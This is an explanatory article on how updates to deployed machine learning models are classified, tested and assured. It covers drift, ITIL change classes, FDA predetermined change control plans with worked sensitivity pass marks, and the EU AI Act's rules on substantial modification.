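# Scheduled and unplanned updates to deployed AI models: how each is documented, tested and assured

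## What counts as a scheduled, a reactive and a pre-specified update

A machine learning model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure fits to data. Companies usually stop training a model before release, so it stays the same while the world changes, and eventually someone has to update it. For example, a bank might use a model to score card payments for fraud. Every month, its engineers retrain the model on recent transactions and put the new version into service. Then criminals begin using a trick that was not in its training data. Losses climb, and the engineers work overnight to train the existing model further on a few hundred examples of the new fraud.

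The monthly change is a *scheduled retraining*, because a calendar set its date in advance. The overnight one is *reactive fine-tuning*, because it began when somebody observed a problem in the deployed model. A model that serves for years may go through dozens of both, and each time the bank, its customers and its supervisors have to ask whether tests of an earlier version are still evidence about the current one. Most written rules for updates depend less on timing than on whether someone wrote down the content and method of the change, and the pass marks it had to meet, before making it. An update documented this way is *pre-specified*, and it can start on a set date or in response to a problem.

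### What changes and what stays fixed

A *permanent update* is a change to a deployed model's parameters that replaces the served version until the next change. Operators can also alter what users get without changing the parameters, and can usually undo these changes in minutes. For example, the operator of a chatbot can rewrite the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that a language model receives before every conversation. It can also add a filter that blocks certain inputs or outputs, or route some requests to a different model.

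*Building a reactive Fraud Prevention Platform*, a post on the engineering blog of the British bank Monzo, describes a system that separates the two kinds of change. "Detectors", typically machine learning models, estimate whether a payment is fraudulent. Separate "action controls" decide what to do about it, from showing a warning screen to opening an investigation. Engineers can replace any one of these without changing the others. In the opening example, a bank with this design could also tighten an action control on the night of the new fraud and leave the model unchanged until the monthly retrain. Such changes can have their own schedules and tests. *SR-Fraud* (2026), a design for a payment-fraud agent that uses a large language model, has a weekly cycle that revises the agent's "knowledge state" under the same thresholds each time.

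Retraining usually means fitting a fresh model of the same design to newer data. Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, distinguish sliding-window retraining, which uses only the latest data, from full-history retraining, which uses all the data, old and new. Fine-tuning starts from the existing parameters and continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. People use it in emergencies because it is quicker and cheaper, but a team can also fine-tune every Monday or retrain from scratch after an incident.

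In the timeline in *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026), a team that decides to retrain gets its new model only after training and deployment, and the old model makes every prediction until then. The paper also separates models that stay frozen between retrains from models that adjust slightly after every labelled example. Frozen models are common in industry, and "version" has a clear meaning only for them. A model that learns from each payment keeps changing, so the version tested one day is no longer in service the next.

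A *snapshot* is one fixed, identifiable version of a model. A product name may not always refer to the same snapshot. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026, the name "gpt-5.6" routes requests to the model gpt-5.6-sol. For Anthropic's Claude models, a short name such as claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the latest dated snapshot of that version. From the 4.6 generation onward, each name belongs to one snapshot, whose weights (parameters) and configuration Anthropic does not update. A customer who uses a name that can be redirected to a new snapshot can receive a permanent update without changing any code.

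*Rollback* means putting an earlier version back into service, which is possible only if someone has kept that version. The retraining pipeline in Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine learning systems, stores a pointer to the previous model for this purpose. AWS's *Change enablement in the cloud* describes a faster arrangement in which the old environment keeps running, idle, alongside the new one, so that operators can send users back to it if the new one fails.

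### Drift

The usual reason for updating a model is *drift*, a change over time in the model's input data or in the relation between inputs and their right answers. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines drift as a difference in $p_t(X, y)$ between two times, where $p_t(X, y)$ is the distribution of inputs $X$ and right answers $y$ at time $t$. Drift is "virtual" if $p(X)$ changes, as when the bank's customers start shopping abroad more. It is "real" if $p(y \mid X)$ changes, as when a pattern of payments that used to be harmless now indicates theft.

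Real drift is more dangerous than virtual drift and harder to see, because detecting it typically takes labelled data, and fraud labels come late. *SR-Fraud* assumes that a week's outcomes become known only two weeks afterwards. Virtual drift shows up immediately but may have little effect on performance. In a public set of 590,000 card transactions, Dasari found that 190 of the 428 input features had shifted strongly between the first half and the second, yet a model's performance did not consistently fall. Even real drift may not matter to the people who use the model. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions. If the price of studio apartments changes and the price of mansions does not, retraining brings almost no benefit.

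Drift takes several forms:

- **Abrupt drift** replaces one pattern with another at a single point. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) cites the sudden change in what consumers bought when COVID-19 arrived.
- **Gradual drift** takes place over a transition period. The example in *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) is of fraudsters who adapt their techniques over months and wear down a model's effectiveness without any obvious sign.
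- **Recurring drift** brings an old pattern back, as when fraud rises around Black Friday each year.

Scheduled updates can be timed for predictable events such as Black Friday, but not for a pandemic. Updates triggered by an alarm can miss criminals' slow adaptation, which may never produce a day bad enough for anyone to raise one. It is not obvious which approach works better, so researchers have had to test them by experiment.

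### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Organisations were deciding how to approve changes to live computer systems long before those systems contained machine learning. Many follow ITIL, a widely used library of guidance on running IT services, which sorts changes into three classes. The US tax agency's rules, the IRS's *Change Management Policy* (2026), follow its fourth edition. A *standard* change is a low-risk change that follows an approved, repeatable procedure and so has its authorisation in advance. A *normal* change goes through assessment and approval before anyone makes it. An *emergency* change gets faster handling because it has to resolve, or head off, a serious disruption. (Version 5 has since replaced ITIL 4, though according to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained* the guides to individual practices stayed as they were at first, with revisions planned for the second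 half of 2026.)

The classes differ mainly in when changes are scrutinised. Virginia Tech's *Operational Change Management Standard* requires scrutiny of what it calls routine changes at the start. Staff document the procedure, assess its risk and get it approved once. Authorised people may then use it as often as they need, recording each use but without a new risk assessment or approval. A high-risk procedure cannot qualify as routine. In an emergency, some of the scrutiny can come after the change. IRS staff may record an emergency change as soon as practicable and finish the assessment afterwards, but a review must follow, and the agency requires a working way to roll back or recover from any change, urgent or not. Virginia Tech's form for an emergency change still has a field for an approver, with a note that the signature is an acknowledgement after the fact.

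The overnight fix resembles an emergency change, but the monthly retrain only loosely resembles a standard one. Virginia Tech expects a routine procedure to vary little from one use to the next, as when the same security patch is installed on forty servers. Retraining runs the same script each time, but on different data, so it produces a different model. Whoever approves the procedure does so without seeing the models it will produce, so a great deal depends on the *acceptance criteria*, the pass marks that each new version must meet before release. AWS acknowledges a similar limit for automated pipelines in general: an organisation can deploy on demand once it has certified a pipeline, but certification does not guarantee that a change will do no harm. Regulators have nonetheless adopted the idea of approval in advance, most fully in the predetermined change control plans that the US Food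 and Drug Administration authorises for medical devices.

### Three separate questions

People often confuse three largely independent questions about a model update: what started it, whether its content and tests were written down beforehand, and who approved it.

Google Cloud's guide lists five things that can start an update: a person runs the pipeline by hand, a scheduled run comes due, new training data arrives, performance drops, or the incoming data shifts. All five start the same pipeline, which checks the data, trains a model, compares it with the current one and promotes it only if it does better. Schedules vary widely. The payments company Stripe announced nightly training of its fraud models, according to Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*, while *CyberSentinel* (2025), a system for detecting suspicious logins, retrains its model every 30 days and replaces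 the old one. The alternative to a schedule is a *trigger*, a measured condition that starts retraining or a new round of tests.

A trigger-based update can be almost entirely written down in advance. *ChequeMark* (2026), a study of cheque fraud, proposes such a plan, which the bank has not yet put into service. The monitoring system raises an alert if the model's average score over 30 days falls more than 5% below its baseline, or if a specified statistical test shows that important inputs have shifted. Once the responsible people agree, the pipeline takes twelve months of labelled data, retrains all three component models by a fixed method and tests them on data held back from training. If the plan also set a score that the result must reach, the update would be pre-specified, even though nobody knows when it will run. *SHERLOCK* (2025), a risk model for online shopping, has a similar trigger,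 a 5% fall in a seven-day average, but the fall starts a fine-tuning cycle automatically, without waiting for approval.

The table applies the three questions to the bank from the opening.

| What starts it | Content and tests written beforehand | Content or tests decided at the time |
|---|---|---|
| **The calendar** | The monthly retrain: same script, same pass marks. The risk committee approved the procedure once, a year ago. | The quarterly release: a retrained model plus two new input features and a fix that engineers added that week. A product manager signs it off on the day. |
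| **An observed problem** | The error rate crosses a written threshold and starts the monthly script early, with the same pass marks. The committee's original approval covers it. | The overnight fine-tuning on the new fraud. The manager on call agrees by phone, and a review follows. |

The top right cell is the easiest to overlook because a regular release date makes an update look planned. A planned release can also bring changes that nobody chose. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes the company's 2023 explanation that customers could stay on a fixed version because the new release had improved on most measures but might have become worse at some tasks.

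The bottom right cell is not entirely fixed, because the bank could write a procedure for overnight fixes in advance. The procedure could cover how to collect examples, how much the model's behaviour on ordinary payments may change, and which tests to run before release. The bank cannot specify the examples themselves, since the fraud does not exist yet. Some part of a reactive update will always be unanticipated, but a regulator or a company can limit how large that part is.

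### What an assurance is

A *safety assurance* is a claim that the version now in service is safe enough for its use, with evidence that applies to that version. The evidence is the harder part to supply, because a test of a bank's fraud model in January doesn't cover the version in service in June if the bank has replaced the model five times since. Ordinary IT management handles part of this problem with what the IRS calls a configuration baseline, an approved and documented state of a system against which staff can trace later changes. The *ChequeMark* plan's counterpart for models is a registry of each version's training date, settings and test results, plus prediction logs that record which version produced each score.

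Test evidence can stop applying because the model has changed or because the conditions it was tested under have changed. Keeping a fixed snapshot of the model prevents only the first problem. Monitoring addresses the second, but it also depends on the model version. In arc42's *fraud detection drift detected within 1 hour*, a worked example of requirements for a payment platform, the monitoring job compares live traffic every 15 minutes with the baseline of the approved release, so a new release needs a new baseline. Both problems arise in a rollback, which restores a version with its old test results intact but also brings back whatever weakness prompted the update.

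When the bank updates a model to fix a mismatch with the world, some of its evidence about the old version no longer applies to the new one. It has to replace that evidence through *re-evaluation*, which means running safety or performance tests again on the changed model. Pre-specification helps, because a procedure that has produced eleven good models gives some reason to expect the twelfth to be good. But that record is evidence about the procedure, and it supports a claim about the twelfth model only to the extent that the new data resemble the earlier data and the acceptance tests would catch a bad model.

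Five kinds of evidence bear on how well this works in practice. Written rules show what companies must document and test, but not whether they do it. Statistical theory can prove how a long series of updates affects error rates, under assumptions that real data may violate. Experiments can establish cause by holding everything but the update constant, though most use small models or recorded data. Audits of public records count what developers disclosed and miss any update that left no public trace. Case reports follow single updates from decision to aftermath in more detail than any other source, but people tend to write them when something has gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often updates fail.

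## Medical device rules: retraining approved in advance and changes outside the plan

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices of moderate or high risk before companies may sell them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. A company generally has to apply again to make a significant change. This works reasonably well for a hip implant, but a company that retrained a diagnostic model every six months could have to file two applications a year and wait for a decision on each.

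In a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), the company describes the changes it expects to make to a device, how it will make them and which tests each new version must pass. It sends the plan to FDA with the application for the device itself. If FDA authorises both, the company can make those changes later without asking again. Such an update is *pre-authorised* because a regulator approved the procedure before anybody trained the new model.

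### Legal basis and limits

FDA proposed these plans in a 2019 discussion paper. In December 2022 Congress put them into law as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers two routes to market. Most AI devices take the *510(k)* route for moderate risk, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. High-risk devices need *premarket approval* (PMA), which requires clinical evidence. Under section 515C, a change consistent with an authorised plan needs neither a new 510(k) nor a supplement to the PMA. FDA also authorises plans through a third route, De Novo, for novel devices of low or moderate risk.

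FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) contains the agency's advice on what to put in a plan. The agency reissued the document in August 2025, and that version is current (FDA, 2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), summarises the August text, and the plan it describes has the same three parts and decision path as in the December 2024 version. The guidance is not binding, but a company with an authorised plan can break the law by departing from that plan.

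A plan can cover only changes that keep the device's intended use, and FDA prefers a short list of specific modifications that the company can test. Brown and Szewczyk give examples from the guidance. The maker of a skin-lesion tool could plan to support more smartphones, provided their cameras meet a minimum specification, but not to add heat imaging or offer the tool directly to patients. The maker of a patient monitor could plan to retrain its model to reduce false alarms, but not to add a new predictive claim.

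Plans are also optional, as agency staff told manufacturers in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the December text. Most AI devices on the US market do not have one. Other countries are moving toward a similar approach. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (September 2026) describes final guidance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. That guidance covers all medical software and also assumes that the intended use stays the same.

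### What the company writes down

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible bleeding on CT scans of the head, so that radiologists read those scans first. The company wants to keep retraining the model on scans from its customers' hospitals.

The plan opens with the *description of modifications*, which lists each change the company intends to make and the performance it expects afterwards. Here the list might have two entries, one for retraining on new scans of the same type and one for accepting images from additional scanner models. For each change, the company states whether software will install it automatically or people will be involved, and whether every hospital will get the same version. It also states how often it expects to update, which in the December 2024 wording can range from once a year or less to continuously.

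Next comes the *modification protocol*, which has four components:

- **Data management.** The company explains how it will collect and label new scans and how it will divide them. Training data fit the model, tuning data help engineers choose between candidate models, and test data measure the result. The test data must be *sequestered*, meaning that nobody can use them during development, and they should generally come from hospitals that supplied no training data.
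- **Retraining.** The company identifies which parts of the model may change, by what method, and what will start the process.
- **Performance evaluation.** The company fixes the study design, the measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria in advance. It also has to check that features it did not mean to change have not got worse.
- **Update procedures.** The company describes how it will install the new version, what it will tell users and how it will monitor results in hospitals. Brown and Szewczyk add cybersecurity tests and criteria for rollback.

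FDA does not favour one kind of timing over another. Its examples of retraining triggers are new data reaching a certain quantity and the company observing drift, and its question about expected frequency also allows for a fixed schedule. The company could therefore retrain every January and July, after every 20,000 scans, or when its monitoring detects a shift in the images. It would have to supply the same four components in each case.

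In the last part, the *impact assessment*, the company compares the device after each modification with the unmodified device, sets out the benefits and risks (including bias), and explains how the protocol's tests control those risks. It must also consider how the modifications affect one another and what their combined effect is. For example, retraining on new scans and adding support for a new scanner might each be harmless, but a model that has been through both could do worse on images from the old scanners.

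FDA sees all this before it authorises the plan, but it does not see the later models before their release. The company generates the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it in its own quality system, the set of controlled procedures and records that every device maker must have. If the company later applies for a different change, it summarises the updates made under the plan, and FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

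FDA also recommends that manufacturers use the labelling to tell users about the plan and, as updates go out, to describe what changed, the data behind the change and the device's current performance. Devices that carry a unique device identifier need a new one for each new version, which makes it easier to link an incident to a particular version.

### A pass mark worked through

Suppose the bleeding detector's plan has this criterion: the lower 95% confidence bound on sensitivity must exceed 88%. *Sensitivity* is the share of scans with bleeding that the software flags. The company tests each new version on 500 sequestered scans that are known to show bleeding. If the software flags a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ scans, a common approximation for the lower bound is

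$$L = \hat{p} - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

A version that flags 455 of the 500 has an observed sensitivity of 91% and a lower bound of about 88.5%, so it passes. A version that flags 450 has an observed sensitivity of 90% but a lower bound of about 87.4%, so it fails. Its observed sensitivity is above 88%, but 500 cases are too few for that result to rule out a true sensitivity below 88%.

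Small details of the statistical plan can decide whether a model passes. The formula above requires at least 453 correct scans, while the Wilson interval, another standard method, requires 455. If nobody had named the formula beforehand, a company with 453 or 454 correct scans could choose the one under which its model passed.

The size of the test set matters at least as much. A model with a true sensitivity of 91% would pass on only about two-thirds of random sets of 500 positive scans, so the company would have to shelve a good update about a third of the time. With 2,000 positive scans, it would pass more than 99% of the time. Collecting that many is hard because bleeding is uncommon, and the company has to find the scans at hospitals it did not use for training and get experts to label them.

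The company does not release the version that flagged 450 scans. FDA wants the protocol to state that if a modification fails its evaluation and the company cannot resolve the failure, the company will record the failure and will not make the change. The company may test again only if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan. A batch of corrupted image files would presumably qualify, but bad luck would not. This restriction matters because repeated attempts would undermine the pass mark. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% has a little over a one-in-three chance of passing a single test, but about a three-in-four chance of passing at least one of three independent tests.

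FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one, so clearing 88% is not enough. Suppose the original flagged 465 of the same 500 scans. The version with 455 meets the floor but misses ten more bleeds than the device FDA reviewed, and the plan needs criteria for deciding whether that is acceptable. A series of acceptable losses could add up to an unacceptable one if the company compared each version only with the one before. Comparing only with the original could let through a version much worse than the one hospitals now use.

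Congress set a similar reference point in section 515C. A company that uses another device as a predicate for its own 510(k) must compare its product with the version of the predicate that FDA authorised before any changes under a plan. An updated version becomes eligible as a predicate once FDA has cleared it in a later 510(k).

All this depends on having definite outcomes to count, such as bleeds found and missed. A chatbot that discusses symptoms has no single equivalent of sensitivity. According to the Congressional Research Service, FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI as of June 2026. In August, FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

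### A fix that nobody planned

Suppose a hospital installs a new type of scanner and its radiologists notice that the software is missing small bleeds. The company's engineers collect 300 scans from the machine and fine-tune the model over a weekend. Whether they may release the updated model on Monday depends on two questions in FDA's flowchart: did the description of modifications include this change, and did the company follow the protocol's methods and meet its standard when making it?

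| The fix | New application before release? |
|---|---|
| The plan lists new scanner models; the company followed the protocol and met the criteria | No. The company documents the change and releases it. |
| The plan lists new scanner models; the company skipped a step or missed a criterion | In most cases, yes. |
| The plan does not mention scanners; the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Yes. |
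| The plan does not mention scanners; the change could not have that effect | No. The company documents the change. |

The update in the first row is reactive but needs no new approval, because the company foresaw that kind of problem and agreed on the tests with the FDA. It may still take longer than a weekend, because the protocol will probably require sequestered test scans from several hospitals that have the new machine.

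The last two rows apply the ordinary test for device changes. A company needs a new 510(k) for a 510(k) device if a change "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The threshold is lower for a PMA device, where any change affecting safety or effectiveness needs a supplement unless an exception applies. New parameters that alter which bleeds the software finds would probably meet both thresholds.

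Repairs may be an exception. Under FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes to 510(k) devices, a change made solely to return a device to its most recently cleared specification is unlikely to need a new 510(k). The company could argue that its fix only restores the sensitivity FDA originally cleared. This is easier to argue for an ordinary bug, where a programmer can correct one faulty line and show that the rest of the code is unchanged. Fine-tuning, however, can change the model's output on any scan, including scans from hospitals that never had the problem.

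### Deviations from the plan

A *deviation* occurs when a company does not or cannot follow its authorised plan. FDA's examples include failures in data management or retraining and failure to meet the performance criteria. A company can skip a planned change, or file a new application for a change the plan would have covered, without deviating. Together with the rule on failed tests, this seems to mean that a company deviates if it releases a model that failed its tests, but not if it shelves the model.

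Deviating from the approved plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that a company may not ship across state lines. FDA can respond with a seizure or a court injunction. A company that thinks its departure from the plan is minor can discuss it with the agency first.

An unplanned change can also delay the planned ones. FDA staff explained in the webinar that a company can use an authorised plan only with the version of the device for which FDA established it. If the company makes a significant change outside the plan, it must submit a new application for the modified device, and include the plan again if it wants to keep using it. The emergency fix for one scanner could therefore delay the July retraining for every hospital.

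### Corrections and recalls

Permission to change a device is separate from the duty to report a problem with it. Under the federal regulation on corrections and removals, 21 CFR Part 806, a *correction* is a repair, modification, adjustment or relabelling of a device without moving it from where people use it. A software update to a hospital's bleeding detector fits that definition. If the company began the correction to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a violation of the law that may present such a risk, it must report to FDA within 10 working days of starting. For other corrections, the company keeps a record with its reasons for not reporting. The rule does not apply to an update that improves a device's performance or quality without reducing a health risk or remedying a violation.

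FDA uses the word *recall* for both corrections and removals of products that violate the law. A company can therefore recall its software by sending out a patch, without hospitals having to return anything.

Whether a company must report a change under Part 806 depends on why it made the change. If the July retraining also fixes the missed bleeds, and the company knew that they endangered patients, it may have to report the update even though it was scheduled and authorised in advance. Section 515C removes the need for a new application, which is separate from the duty to report. The reporting deadline runs from the start of the correction, so Part 806 does not itself delay a repair, but having to wait for authorisation does.

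### Do these rules slow urgent repairs?

FDA aims to decide an ordinary 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. For some changes to their own devices, companies can use the faster special 510(k), which has a 30-day target. Even 30 days is a long time if the software is missing bleeds now. The IT rules allow staff to make an emergency change first and complete the assessment afterwards, but there is no close equivalent for changes to a model's parameters.

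The closest provision is 21 CFR 814.39(d), which covers PMA devices. It lets a company make certain changes before FDA approves them, if new information prompted the changes and they make the device safer. The company must file a specially marked supplement that explains the basis for the change and gives its effective date, and it must wait for FDA to acknowledge receipt. Most of the permitted changes are to labelling, such as a stronger warning, a clearer safety instruction or the removal of an unsupported claim. The rest are changes to quality controls or manufacturing that give added assurance about the device, such as a new test method. Retraining a model is a design change and does not fit easily into either category. Most AI devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, so the provision does not apply to them.

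Despite the delay, a company can usually reduce the danger without retraining the model. It can tell hospitals not to use the software with the new scanner, switch off the function at the affected sites or roll back to an earlier version. If the plan includes rollback criteria, the company has already decided when to roll back. These measures give the engineers time to test a permanent fix properly.

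The reply is strong when the last update caused the fault. It is weaker when conditions have changed, because the earlier version was not trained on images from the new scanner either. Restricting use would then be the only quick remedy, and it would send patients at that hospital back to the ordinary queue. Whether that is worse than relying on a fix tested on a few dozen scans depends on how often the software was missing bleeds and how much the queue matters. For most faults the restriction seems safer, because hospital staff know the software is off and can plan around it, whereas a hasty fix may have faults that nobody knows about. The exception would be a device that patients cannot do without, such as software that controls a ventilator.

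Companies can also shorten the wait by planning for repairs in advance. If this company had listed new scanner models in its description of modifications, it would need test scans but no new application. Companies therefore have an incentive to list as many kinds of repair as they can foresee, although FDA prefers a short and specific list.

### Running a plan: the AEGIS proposal

FDA leaves each company to propose its own thresholds for acceptable drift, tolerable performance loss and when to roll back. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) presents software that applies such thresholds automatically. Each time new data arrive, the software retrains the model and assesses whether the new candidate is good enough to release, with four possible outputs: approve, conditional approval, clinical review and reject. It separately checks whether the version already in use is still safe,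 and raises an alarm if it seems not to be.

The separation is useful because the answers can come in any combination. The worst combination is a rejected candidate and an alarm, because the company then has no acceptable replacement for a model that may be failing.

The team's first test used intensive-care records from two hospitals and a conventional model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system scored every version of the model on the same 4,067 held-out patients. The first version had a sensitivity of 0.723, which became the fixed reference. The team then added ten batches of data. The first five came from the original hospital, and the team built the later ones to trigger particular decisions.

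| Batch | Sensitivity of new model | Drift score | Decision on new model | Alarm on released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5: same hospital | 0.742–0.753 | 0 | Approve | No |
| 6: second hospital | 0.809 | 0.412 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7: contaminated training data | 0.702 | 0 | Clinical review | No |
| 8: 100 patients with distorted measurements | 0.697 | 1.0 | Approve | Yes |
| 9: clean data | 0.824 | 0.029 | Approve | No |
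| 10: 25,000 patients with corrupted data | 0.428 | 1.0 | Reject | Yes |

Batch 7 shows the value of a fixed reference. The candidate's sensitivity was above 0.66, the hard limit for clinical review, but it was 0.021 below the first model's, more than the permitted drop of 0.015. The candidate would have passed under a plan with only a hard limit.

The decision on batch 8 is harder to defend. The system approved the candidate even though its sensitivity was 0.697, slightly lower than that of the model it had just sent for clinical review. Afdideh and colleagues report that a simpler version of their rules, without the separate alarm, would have sent this candidate for review too. They argue that danger to the released model strengthens the case for deploying an acceptable replacement. That may be right in an emergency, but it means that a candidate can be judged more leniently because the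 released model is in danger. A company that wants such an exception should write it into the plan, where FDA can examine it.

The model's ROC-AUC, a common summary of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, was 0.922 at the start and still 0.912 in batch 10, even though the model missed more than half of the sepsis cases in that batch. A dangerous model could therefore have been released under a plan that set a pass mark only for ROC-AUC.

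The team designed batches 6 to 10 to produce particular outcomes, so these batches show that the decision rules work as written but little about how well the system would detect real problems. The researchers therefore ran a separate test of the drift score, which compares 34 patient features with a reference sample from the first hospital. For each batch size, they drew 100 batches from each hospital. At the preset threshold, the score raised no false alarms for patients from the first hospital. For patients from the second, it crossed the threshold in none of the batches of 100 patients, 11% of the batches of 200 and all of the batches of 500. A small intensive-care unit might need months to admit 500 patients, and the drift would go unflagged in the meantime.

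The score also measures only virtual drift. A change in how doctors treat sepsis, for example, might cause real drift, which the system could detect only indirectly, through worse performance on labelled cases.

The second test involved real differences between groups of patients. The model outlined brain tumours on MRI scans, and the researchers scored its overlap with expert outlines from 0 to 1. They set a floor of 0.676 and added a stricter rule that no candidate could score below the last fully approved version on a fixed set of scans. The first two candidates, trained on only 200 and 400 cases, fell below the floor. The next five passed, and the best reached 0.742. The system then rejected the five after that, although their scores, between 0.698 and 0.723, were all above the floor.

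The strict rule prevented the gradual loss that FDA's double comparison is meant to catch, but it may have been too strict. It compared averages and made no allowance for chance, although scores varied widely from scan to scan. A candidate that scored 0.742 by luck would have raised the required score for every later candidate. The rejected models also did well on newly arriving scans, where the score rose from 0.892 for the last approved version to 0.931 for the fourth rejected one. Some of that rise may have come from easier scans. But if the new scans were typical of what hospitals now saw, the fixed test set was causing the rejection of models that suited current patients better. FDA asks companies to explain how newer data will complement or replace older data, so a plan can include a rule for renewing the test set. However, each renewal makes it harder to compare the latest version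 with the one FDA originally reviewed.

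## The EU AI Act and bank supervision: two other ways to sort model changes

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also lets a company specify changes to a model in advance, but for many kinds of system nobody outside the company has to approve the plan. Bank supervisors have been sorting model changes for longer, and in Europe they do it partly by how much a change would reduce the capital that the bank must hold.

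The Act's heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as examples. The fraud model in the opening example would not be high-risk, because the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Before selling a high-risk system, its *provider*, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements for data quality, human oversight, accuracy and other matters. Providers of hiring software do this assessment themselves, while for many medical devices an independent assessor called a notified body takes part.

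### What makes a modification substantial

A *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) of the Act applies the term to changes made after a system goes on sale, and it sets two conditions. The change must be one that the provider had not "foreseen or planned" in the initial conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If $U$ means that the change was unforeseen, $C$ that it affects compliance and $P$ that it alters the purpose, then

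$$\text{substantial} = U \land (C \lor P)$$

A foreseen change is therefore never substantial, even if it alters every output. Some unforeseen changes are not substantial either. For example, rewriting code to run faster with identical results affects neither compliance nor purpose.

Article 43(4) has a further rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the explanatory text before the articles, describes this kind of learning as automatic adaptation. A model that engineers retrain twice a year and freeze in between may not fit that description. This probably doesn't matter, because Article 3(23) already excludes foreseen or planned changes for every kind of system. But the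 changes must be planned in the conformity assessment, so a retraining date that appears only in the engineers' calendar would not be enough.

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. For pre-determined changes, the provider must describe in detail the changes and the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. The provider must also supply signed and dated test reports and describe relevant changes over the system's life, so it has to document emergency fixes too. These requirements are much less specific than the FDA's advice on predetermined change control plans. Annex IV does not mention sequestered test data, or what a provider should do when a new version fails its tests.

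### One hiring model, two updates

Suppose a vendor sells retailers a model that ranks applicants for shop jobs. The model's conformity assessment describes retraining it every January and July, using a fixed method and the latest twelve months of applications. The vendor may release a new version only if its rankings agree closely enough with those of an expert panel and men and women reach the shortlist at similar rates, with the lower rate at least 90% of the higher.

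In July the new version shortlists 24% of the men in the test set and 22.5% of the women, a ratio of about 0.94. Its rankings agree well with the panel's, and the vendor releases the update. The update needs no new conformity assessment because the vendor foresaw the change.

If the new version had shortlisted only 20% of the women, the ratio would have been 0.83. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, an issue paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) notes that pre-determined changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. The vendor could not have released this version under its plan, even though the update followed the planned method and date.

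In October, a retailer notices that the model ranks people returning from parental leave near the bottom. Over a weekend, the vendor's engineers fine-tune it on 400 applications that experienced recruiters have re-ranked. The change was unplanned and the model's purpose is the same, so the change is substantial only if it affects compliance.

Read literally, "affects" covers improvements. A fix that brings a non-compliant model into line with the Act's requirements affects compliance, and so would almost any serious repair. A narrower reading would count only changes that might make matters worse. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, gives this reading some support, and it is relevant because the AI Act took its concept of substantial modification from that area of law. In Schnurr's summary, the Blue Guide's criteria are whether a change takes the product outside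 its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Under the guide, companies may also treat software updates and repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, but "affect" is ambiguous there too.

The narrower reading seems to me the better policy, but it would save the vendor less work than it appears to. The 400 examples might have made the rankings worse for another group, such as older applicants. To find out, the vendor would have to rerun the fairness and accuracy tests, which are much of the work of a new assessment.

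### The duty to correct a system at once

Article 20 applies when a provider has reason to think that a system it has sold does not conform to the Act. The provider must "immediately" take corrective action to bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and tell affected customers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

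The vendor has to act immediately, but its repair may need a new conformity assessment before release. The list of permitted actions resolves most of this conflict, because the vendor can disable the ranking on Friday and release the repaired model once it has finished the assessment. Until then, recruiters can read the applications themselves, which for shop jobs takes the retailer some working hours.

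The vendor also controls how long the assessment takes, because it assesses itself and does not have to wait in a queue as it would for an FDA decision. According to Schnurr, the Blue Guide lets a company skip tests of aspects that a modification did not affect. This helps less after fine-tuning, because the vendor would first have to show which aspects the new parameters did not affect.

Quick fixes that avoid retraining are not automatically exempt. Article 3(23) covers any change to the AI *system*, including its filters, settings and instructions as well as the model's parameters. If the vendor responds to the October complaint by lowering the shortlist cut-off, that still changes who gets an interview. As under FDA's rules, the safest course is to plan for the type of repair in advance, in this case by describing corrective fine-tuning and its tests in the first assessment.

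Providers may find it tempting to abuse that option when they assess their own systems. Schnurr notes that they can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. The FDA can reject a plan that covers too much, but a hiring vendor assessing its own system could write "retraining and corrective fine-tuning as required" and meet no objection until a national authority looked at the file, perhaps years later. A provider that writes something so vague has arguably not foreseen any change, but the Act does not say how specific a plan has to be.

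### Cases without a clear answer

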